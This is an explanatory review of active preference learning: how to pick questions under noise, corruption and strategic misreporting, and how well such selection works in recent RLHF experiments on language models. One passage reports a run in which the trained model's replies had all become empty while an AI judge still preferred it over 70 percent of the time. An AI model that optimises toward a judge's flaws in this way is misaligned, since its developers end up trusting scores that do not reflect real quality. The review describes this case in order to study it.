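A learner can find out which kind of noise it faces by repeating a few questions near the boundary. Someone who slips on 5 percent of answers will give the same answer twice in about 90 percent of repeats, while someone who is undecided will do so in only half. These rates assume that people don't remember their first answer.

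If only predictions matter, the learner can decline to predict where the answer is nearly a coin flip. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) shows that this restores the exponential saving, but it doesn't help much with recovering the utility function. Suppose the planner's learner may abstain wherever the likelier answer has a chance below 55 percent. It can then leave 6.4 percent of projects undecided, and it needs to know the boundary only to within 0.05, which leaves values uncertain by 0.1.

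### When no linear utility function fits

Suppose a committee of three planners votes on each project. Each planner cares about a different feature and votes yes if that feature is above average, and a project passes if it gets at least two yes votes. No linear utility function describes this rule. If each feature is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, independently of the others, a linear rule with equal weights gets one project in eight wrong, even though the committee never makes a mistake.

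Computer scientists call this the agnostic setting. They assume only that the best linear classifier is wrong on some share ν of inputs. To get within e of that error rate, a passive learner needs on the order of d·ν/e² answers. Hanneke and Yang give a lower bound for active learners of about d·ν²/e², which is ν times the passive learner's number.

For a long time, nobody knew whether active learners could reach that lower rate in general. As recently as June 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarised earlier work as showing that they could not do much better than passive learners in this setting. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that they can. For every family of classifiers, the main term in the number of answers an active learner needs is the passive learner's main term multiplied by a factor proportional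 to ν. If ν is one eighth, as with the equal-weights rule, and e is 0.01, the two formulas give 1,250 answers per feature for a passive learner and 156 for an active one, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

Both numbers grow as 1/e², whereas with the planner's noise, an active learner's requirement grew only as 1/e. A small excess error also no longer determines the weights, because two linear rules with quite different weights can be almost equally accurate. The learner obtains a good linear approximation, and the best one depends on the mix of projects that arrive.

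Skipping carries an extra risk here. Suppose 1 percent of all answers would be wrong in some unknown pattern. A learner that asks about every input gets 1 percent wrong answers. If it asks about only 2 percent of inputs and all the errors fall among them, half its answers are wrong. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, therefore spread the questions out:

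1. Give every candidate classifier the same score at the start.
2. For each input, add up the scores of the candidates that predict yes and of those that predict no. The closer the totals, the more the candidates disagree.
3. Pick a question at random from the inputs with strong disagreement, instead of always taking the one with the most.
4. Multiply the score of every candidate that got the answer wrong by about 0.99, so that no single answer eliminates any of them.

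The full method also limits the influence of any cluster of similar candidates, since the learner might otherwise settle on the wrong cluster. Price and Zhou prove that the method needs at most about log N times as many answers as the best possible method for the same inputs, where N is the number of meaningfully different candidates. They also show that avoiding such a logarithmic factor in general is NP-hard. But their guarantee applies only when the allowed excess error is at least a constant multiple of ν. For the committee, that much error is too large to learn much about the weights.

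### Are the most useful questions too hard to answer?

The methods in earlier sections use questions about cases close to the boundary, where people find it hardest to decide. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether a person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, which look the same.

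They trace the problem to volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. They prove that no question scores higher under this rule than one that shows the same option twice. Both answers to that question are equally likely under every candidate, so the answer reveals nothing about which weights are right.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

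information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known.

With two identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the person would almost certainly choose the first option under half of the candidates and the second under the other half, the gain is nearly 1 bit, because the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

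In simulations of four tasks, users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers when the learner maximised information gain, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 when it used volume removal. Letting them answer "about equal" more than halved the wrong answers for both methods. Bıyık and colleagues also tested the two methods with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier, and they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions on the two tasks where they compared the results.

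This is a good reply for the early questions, when the candidates still differ widely. Suppose the learner thinks a project is worth either 3 more or 3 less than the threshold, and the answers follow the logistic formula. The person will be right 95 percent of the time, and the answer provides 0.73 bits. Later, the choice may be between 0.1 more and 0.1 less. The person is then right only 52.5 percent of the time, and the answer provides 0.0018 bits. Lowering the threshold by 3 would make the question easy again but reduce the information to about 0.0003 bits. A learner that maximises information gain therefore also ends up asking about near-ties.

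People generally take longer over close decisions, so the number of answers understates the effort. In this example, the near-tie is still the better question unless it takes more than about five times as long as the easy one. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this by giving each question a penalty and stopping when no question's value exceeds its penalty. Their study measured difficulty with a survey rather than response times, so it doesn't show how much longer a near-tie takes.

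Hesitation can also bias the answers. If the planner says no whenever the noisy value is less than 0.2 above the threshold, the learner will estimate every project's value 0.2 too low, no matter how many answers it gets.

### Judging a description and making a decision

How people learn about a risk can produce another lasting bias. They tend to give rare outcomes more weight when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev called this the description–experience gap in their 2009 review of the evidence.

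In the emergency-room example, a doctor who reads that a patient has an 8 percent chance of a heart attack might choose treatment. The same doctor may have sent many such patients home without seeing any harm, and would do so again on a normal shift. From the doctor's answer, the learner would estimate a c below 0.08, while the doctor's real decisions imply a higher one. Neither value is obviously wrong, because the written question may prompt more careful judgement, while the real decisions show what the doctor does when there are consequences.

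Robertson and colleagues use the same term for the difference between the decisions people usually make and the answers they would give to teach the learner. Suppose a rushed doctor usually treats patients at 15 percent and above but believes the right threshold is 10 percent. To teach the learner the 10 percent threshold, the doctor would have to ask for treatment in every case between 10 and 15 percent, although they usually don't treat those patients. Robertson and colleagues measure the gap by the number of cases in that range. People should therefore be told whether to give their usual decision or the one they think is right.

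### When thresholds shift or people disagree

Some doctors are stricter on some days than on others. Robertson and colleagues call a decision rule cumulative if the chance of a yes never falls as q rises. They prove that anyone with such a rule answers exactly like someone who draws a new threshold T for every case:

chance of a yes at q = chance that T ≤ q.

This covers several kinds of imperfect respondent. A doctor who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time behaves like one whose threshold is c half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. A group of doctors with different thresholds behaves like one doctor who keeps switching between those thresholds.

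A learner that looks for the point where yes and no are equally common recovers the median of these thresholds. If 60 percent of answers come from doctors with c = 0.05 and the rest from doctors with c = 0.30, the estimate is 0.05, and the second group's views have no effect. If the second group's share rises to 51 percent, the estimate jumps to 0.30.

The learner can also look for other points, such as the q at which a quarter of answers are yes, which is the lower quartile of the thresholds. In simulations with 30 questions for each point, Robertson and colleagues recovered the approximate shape of the whole distribution. The method seemed to work less well where there are few thresholds.

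Even the full distribution doesn't show whether one doctor is wavering or several doctors disagree, because both produce the same pattern of answers. To tell them apart, the learner has to record who gave each answer and ask each person several questions. If people give the features different weights, the majority's answers may not follow any linear rule, as with the three planners.

### Choosing whom to ask

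When several people can answer, the learner can also choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often treat all answers as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time. In the paper's model, everyone has the same utility function, but reliability β and cost per question differ from person to person. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility, z, multiplied by β. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and at β = 50 they are almost always right unless the options are nearly equal.

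At each step, the learner either chooses an option using what it has learned so far or asks a particular person a question. It decides by simulating possible future steps to see which choice is likely to give better results. In simulated tests, this worked better than setting aside a fixed period for questions. Results improved further when the learner chose whom to ask as well as when to ask.

The most reliable person isn't necessarily the best one to ask. In this model, an answer gives β²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about z, where p is the chance that the person chooses the better option. For a near-tie, an expert with β = 1 gives four times as much information as a novice with β = 0.5, so the expert is worth up to four times the price. But if the options differ by 4, the expert chooses the better one 98 percent of the time and the novice 88 percent. The novice's answer then gives about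 1.5 times as much information about the size of the difference, because the expert's answer is nearly certain in advance.

Using this requires knowing how reliable each person is, and Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate that from people's answers. They don't cover cases where people's values differ, because the learner would then have to decide whose values should count.

### Wrong answers in the worst places

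A person who wants to mislead the learner can put wrong answers where they do the most damage. Research on contextual search models this by letting an opponent corrupt C of the answers, with C unknown to the learner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the first such method based on bisection. It eliminates a candidate only when it conflicts with more than a certain number of answers. The method's loss is guaranteed to be at most of order C·d³, times logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Each corrupted answer can therefore add a lot to the loss when there are many features.

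Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, reduced the number of large misses (of ε or more) to order C + d·log(1/ε), the best possible rate. Their method works like probabilistic bisection, but with a density over weight vectors. The learner asks at a threshold that leaves equal probability on both sides, ignoring candidates within ε/2 of it. After each answer, it multiplies the density by 3/2 on the side the answer supports and by 1/2 on the other, and leaves the density of the ignored candidates unchanged.

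To see why this works, consider the total probability of the candidates within ε/2 of the true weights. It starts at about (ε/2)^d. Each honest answer after a large miss multiplies it by 3/2, a corrupted answer at worst halves it, and no other honest answer lowers it. Because it can never exceed 1, the number L of large misses with honest answers must satisfy

(3/2)^L · (1/2)^C · (ε/2)^d ≤ 1.

With two features and ε = 0.05, L is at most 18 if nobody lies and 52 if there are 20 lies. The corrupted rounds can add another 20 misses.

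*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) drops the assumption that the function is linear and requires only that it doesn't change too quickly. Its learner uses some questions to check ranges that may be based on corrupted answers.

These bounds count ordinary noise as corruption, so they don't help with the planner, whose answers are all noisy. If a fixed share of answers is false, the resulting error doesn't fade with more answers. Suppose the planner always says yes to the 2 percent of projects furthest out in one direction. With thresholds set at the current estimate, this changes only about 1 percent of answers, but by a large-sample calculation it still leaves a utility-estimation error of about 0.09.

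### When is it in a person's interest to be honest?

People may also give false answers to get later questions that benefit them. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments, where participants usually know the procedure and receive money based on their choices.

Suppose the learner offers a person cash in place of a coin flip that pays $1 or nothing. The offer starts at 5 cents and rises 5 cents at a time until the person accepts. The learner then picks one of the questions at random and carries out the person's choice. If the person's utility is the cube root of the amount of money, the coin flip is worth 12.5 cents to them, so they would accept 15 cents if they answered honestly. But they do best by refusing until the offer reaches 40 cents. They lose little by refusing, because they still get the coin flip if that question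 is picked, and refusing brings higher offers. A learner that took the answers at face value would conclude that the coin flip was worth about three times as much as it is.

Echenique and Prasad give two solutions. The first is to work out the true value from the exaggerated one. This is possible because, under fairly mild assumptions, people who like risk more also stop later, but it requires people to misreport in the way that benefits them most, which they may not manage. The second is to base the payment only on the final decision. They show how this can make answering truthfully the best strategy even when the learner uses bisection, so the learner still needs only O(log(1/ε)) questions.

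Honesty can cost more when there are several unknowns. For general preferences, their method may need exponentially many questions. They do much better for a person's beliefs about which of n events will happen. The number of questions is then

O(n^(3/2)·log n·max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))),

where ε is the error in the estimated beliefs and τ is the most that a person can gain by lying, both with high probability.

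Economists have long used a related idea, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. After someone states a value for the coin flip, the experimenter draws a cash offer at random. The person gets the cash if it exceeds the stated value and the coin flip otherwise, so stating a false value can't improve the outcome and may worsen it. Similarly, people have good reason to answer honestly when a learner will use the estimate to choose for them, though a shopper has good reason to lie if the answers will determine the price.

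### Checking the inputs that the learner skipped

A skipping learner can also miss a serious error in its model because it stops asking about the inputs where the model is wrong. Suppose the planner has the usual utility function but always rejects the 5.2 percent of projects with an expected use above 0.8, because they would overload the roads.

At b = 2.5, all of them lie at least 0.14 from the boundary, on the side where the linear model predicts yes. With the settings used earlier, the band's half-width falls to about 0.11 in the fourth round. From then on, the learner never asks about these projects, and it has discarded the answers it received earlier. It may estimate the trade-off correctly for all the other projects, and its predictions inside the band will look as good as expected. But it will recommend projects that the planner would always reject.

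A passive learner would keep receiving these rejections. If it fitted a linear function anyway, it would probably underestimate the value of expected use for every project, but the large errors far from the boundary would show that something was wrong.

The skipping learner can get the same warning by asking about a small random sample of all arriving projects. With 80 such questions, it has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one no where the linear model requires a yes, and it will get three on average. A single such answer could be a mistake, so the learner should follow it up with questions about similar projects.

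About 3/s random questions give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case from a group that makes up a share s of inputs. For a group of 1 percent, that is 300 questions, far fewer than the roughly 26,000 that the search for balanced thresholds takes.

The learner can also build the check into its method by asking about a random 5 percent of the projects outside the band, instead of skipping them all, and counting each of those answers 20 times. The weighted answers then represent all projects, so the learner can estimate how often any classifier would be wrong overall. But a few heavily weighted answers make the estimates less stable.

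Random checks can't detect a bias that affects every answer in the same way, for example if a planner is stricter when answering questions than in practice. To detect such a bias, the learner needs to compare its predictions with some of the planner's real decisions.

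## Do the savings appear when AI systems learn human preferences?

In recent experiments with language models, the savings from choosing the questions range from none to about tenfold. The largest figures also include the effect of other changes to the training, and most of the answers came from AI models standing in for people. None of the language-model experiments had people answer questions as the learner chose them.

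### Comparisons that are already settled

To train a reward model, developers typically collect prompts with two replies each and ask people which reply is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) looks for the fewest comparisons a learner needs to rank every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner doesn't have to know how much better one reply is than the other. The paper assumes that the difference in utility between two replies is w·z, where z lists the differences in their features, and that the answers follow a known noise formula such as Bradley–Terry.

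Many earlier methods borrow a criterion from experimental design, the statistics of choosing measurements. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any pair. A D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. Both depend only on the width of the confidence intervals. Suppose the learner estimates the difference in utility as 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. A G-optimal learner asks about the first pair because its interval is wider, even though that interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and so already shows which reply is better. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so either reply could be better.

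The simpler of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference.

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the learner asks about the second. Their other algorithm plans its questions in rounds:

1. Ask a first set of questions with a G-optimal design, and estimate the weights.
2. Work out how to divide the next questions among the pairs so that the uncertainty about the unsettled ones shrinks fastest.
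3. Collect the answers and estimate the weights again. Count a pair as settled if its estimated difference is above a set tolerance.
4. Halve the tolerance and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pair is settled.
5. Ask all the questions from these rounds again, and fit the final weights to the new answers alone.

The last step is there because the confidence formula doesn't hold for questions the learner chose using earlier answers. This step doubles the number of answers collected in the rounds.

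The guarantee depends on the particular set of pairs. Let λ be the share of questions that goes to each pair, and let s²(z, λ) be the variance of the estimated difference for pair z, scaled to one answer. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of answers is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of s²(z, λ)/(w·z)².

A set of pairs with clear winners therefore needs far fewer answers than one full of near-ties. Zhao and Jun prove that no method that works for every set of pairs can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. For Bradley–Terry noise, the factor is about 1.2 if no difference in utility exceeds 2, and about 7 if none exceeds 4.

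The other terms make the guarantee impractical. With 100 pairs, 15 features and 95 percent confidence, the formula for step 1 alone requires more than 5 million answers, while Zhao and Jun used 75 in a simulation of that size.

They also give an example where each of d questions tests a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is ε. A G-optimal learner spreads its questions almost evenly and needs about d/ε² answers, while the simpler algorithm needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. But the saving comes from no longer testing the other 99 weights once their signs are clear. Estimating every weight to within ε would still take about d/ε² answers.

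### What Zhao and Jun measured

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which records people's choices between chatbot replies. They took the features from Gemma 2, a small Google language model that they kept fixed, so the algorithm only had to fit linear weights. It picked 50 comparisons at a time and looked up the recorded answers. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out answers better than five baselines, including random choice and a D-optimal design. The D-optimal baseline started well but then improved little. Another baseline, which always chose the pairs with the closest estimated utilities, started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun report the results only as curves and don't say how many answers the algorithm saved.

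Zhao and Jun also had each learner's reward model pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks. On average, the new algorithm's picks scored higher than those of all five baselines, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

The experiments with the round-based algorithm used only simulated data, where it settled more pairs than the baselines after about 10,000 and 20,000 answers. Always asking about the closest pair did badly in these simulations because the close pairs all tested the same direction in the weights, so the answers gave little information about other directions.

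### Counting seconds instead of answers

A question that takes longer to answer can still be worth asking if the answer gives more information. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that used 300 standard numerical features of each word to learn which words people consider positive or negative. The learner could ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative of several words and label it, or to rank several words and mark where the positive ones end.

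The answers came from simulated annotators based on crowd workers' ratings. The response times came from real people recruited through Prolific, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. The total time needed to reach 75 percent accuracy is the number of answers required multiplied by the time per answer.

| Question | Who chose the words | Answers | Seconds each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | Chance | over 2,000 | 4.4 | over 145 |
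| Label one word | Learner | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | Chance | about 700 | 6.5 | 76 |
| Pick one of four and label it | Learner | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four | Chance | 315 | 17.3 | 91 |
| Rank four | Learner | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking four words takes 85 percent fewer answers than labelling single words that the learner chose, but only 42 percent less time. Picking one word out of four takes more answers than ranking but slightly less time. Ranking four random words takes about as long as labelling well-chosen single words, so changing the type of question can save about as much time as choosing the words.

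Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore select the question type with the most expected information per second. Given their measured times, they selected ranking ten words at once, which took about 44 seconds per answer. This reduced the total time by more than 57 percent compared with labels for actively chosen words. Their timing formulas depend only on the question type and the number of words, so they don't account for the extra time people may need when a decision is close.

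In a second test, with over 20,000 landscape photographs, ranking needed 84 percent fewer answers than labelling to reach 63 percent accuracy in predicting which photographs people found attractive. The researchers did not measure response times in this test.

### Robots: learning only what affects behaviour

Robot learners often choose the question expected to give the most information about the utility function's weights. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) proposed a different target in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They argue that working out all the weights can waste questions because many utility functions lead to the same behaviour.

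Suppose the city can build one of two projects, with features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), and the planner's two weights add up to 1. The first project is better when the weight on expected use is above about 0.22. Once the learner has established that the weight is at least 0.3, finding out whether it is 0.5 or 0.6 can't change the decision. The difference might matter for the next pair of projects, though, so this approach suits cases where the learner's decisions are known in advance.

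*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to training language models. It proves that some existing methods that favour outputs with optimistic reward estimates can explore inefficiently. It proposes a method that collects feedback on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The analysis covers a simplified setting without prompts.

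Later work moved from linear utility functions to neural networks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used 12 sets of recorded movements, including those of simulated walking robots and a robotic hand twirling a pen. Each learner could ask for 60 comparisons between short clips, and a program answered using the true rewards with Bradley–Terry noise added. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of tracking a network's uncertainty, each with randomly chosen questions and with actively chosen ones.

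When they chose questions by information gain, all five active learners predicted the answers at least as well as their random counterparts. With the two other selection rules, at least one active learner did worse than random. The paper reports prediction scores but not the number of answers saved. Policies trained on the active learners' reward models were about equally good.

None of the methods predicted crowd workers' answers well. Zhou and Biyik blame disagreement among the workers, and they designed their own method mainly for a single annotator.

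### Where does a tenfold saving come from?

The largest reported saving for language models comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. The answers came from a reward model that was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and that Google had trained on real human choices.

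For each prompt, the learner generates 16 replies. A hundred small networks predict which reply would be preferred in each pair, and the learner asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. When one prompt asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the chosen pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least variation was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and an answer about that pair would reveal almost nothing.

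With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method did as well as a standard one with 200,000. The standard method collected all its answers on the original model's replies before training the policy, whereas the new method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both continuous updating and better questions. A fairer baseline in the same study also updated continuously but picked two of the 16 replies at random. It too did much better than the standard method. Active selection did better than this baseline, but the paper doesn't report how many answers that saved.

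Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which one million answers would match one billion under the standard method. The standard method's results stop at 200,000 answers, so the projection extends that method's curve by a factor of 5,000.

### Clear differences instead of near-ties

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection better by keeping the prompts and the training the same and changing only the rule for picking two replies to each prompt. The replies came from 30 language models of very different quality, and a large language model judged them. The study used these judgments to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table shows the gain in benchmark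 score over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule for picking the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies that are probably among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small model from one family | 0.137 | 0.100 |

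For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large expected differences worked better than 60,000 random pairs. But the fixed rule in the last row did at least as well and needed no answers, because it assumes the larger model's reply is better. Much of this saving therefore seems to come from using pairs with a clear winner, not from learning what the judge prefers.

The savings for reward models were smaller. Active selection needed about 40,000 answers to match the results from the full dataset, and choosing questions at random beat two of the other selection rules. Asking about the most uncertain comparison beat random choice by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a real difference.

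These results are consistent with the case for near-ties. Near-ties help locate a boundary, but fine-tuning needs examples of what to do more often and what to avoid.

### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that picking pairs of replies with a large expected difference in reward didn't help. They used DPO to fine-tune four models of up to seven billion parameters on replies from the model being trained. The active learner picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. The baseline picked pairs at random. Both received the same number of answers, all from AI judges.

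Active selection had no consistent advantage. On general instructions, GPT-5, acting as the judge, preferred the new model to the starting one 54.7 percent of the time after random selection and 49.0 percent after active selection. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of questions and training, 181 seconds instead of 9.

Active selection did seem to prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to avoid harmful replies, some runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered average scores on general benchmarks by about 10 and 12 points with two of the judges. Active selection led to almost no loss. But there were only three runs per setting, and some active selection runs also collapsed on general instructions.

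Judges' preferences can also be misleading. In one case, all 16 sampled replies were empty by the end of training, yet the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 70 percent of the time.

### Why is random choice hard to beat?

The theory predicts only modest savings for many of these systems. Their reward models usually use a Bradley–Terry formula, and when the noise formula is known, skipping reduces the number of answers only by a constant factor. That factor can be small, since a near-tie gives about 1.3 times as much information about a difference in utility as a pair where people pick the better reply 73 percent of the time.

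The pool of questions also limits the gain from selection. If half of all random pairs are informative and the rest useless, perfect selection halves the number of answers needed. If only one pair in 20 is informative, it can cut the number by a factor of 20. Oh and colleagues suggest that replies from the current model already make an informative pool, and that their models needed little steering after pretraining. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models, which produced much more varied replies, and this may be why selection helped more in their study.

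Choosing questions in batches can also waste them. If a learner picks 50 comparisons before seeing any answers, the 50 highest-scoring ones may all test nearly the same thing. The shrinking-band method also works in batches, but its inputs stay varied because it takes whatever arrives inside the band. Asghari and colleagues ask about only one pair per prompt, so a batch can't consist of 64 versions of the same question.

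Training the whole network changes its features, so a question that looked informative under the old features may not be informative under the new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many active designs rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks. Asghari and colleagues still found a benefit from active design while training the full network.

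Ordinary test sets may understate the gain from active learning. A random training sample contains each kind of pair about as often as a test set from the same source. An active learner may do much better on a rare kind, but if that kind makes up 1 percent of the test set, going from 50 to 100 percent correct on it raises overall accuracy by only half a point. A worst-case measure such as utility-estimation error would show the improvement.

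### Which assumptions hold?

None of these experiments meets all the assumptions behind the proofs for linear utility functions.

| Study | Source of the answers | Linear utility on fixed features? | Inputs unaffected by earlier answers? | Noise follows the learner's formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun, chatbot data | People, recorded earlier | Features fixed, linearity assumed | Yes | Unknown |
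| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Simulation based on people's ratings | Approximately | Yes | Approximately |
| Zhou and Biyik, main tests | Program using the true rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | No | No | Yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Features fixed, utility not linear | Yes | Unknown |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and language models | No | No | Unknown |

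The fourth column describes the pool of possible questions before the learner chooses from it. The proofs assume that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but when the replies come from a policy in training, each answer changes the policy and so the replies available later.

The noise formula is exactly right only in the two studies where a program used it to generate the answers. This favours the learners, because they fit the same formula. Answers from a group of people who disagree need not follow any single Bradley–Terry formula, which may be why the methods that Zhou and Biyik tested had trouble predicting crowd workers' answers.
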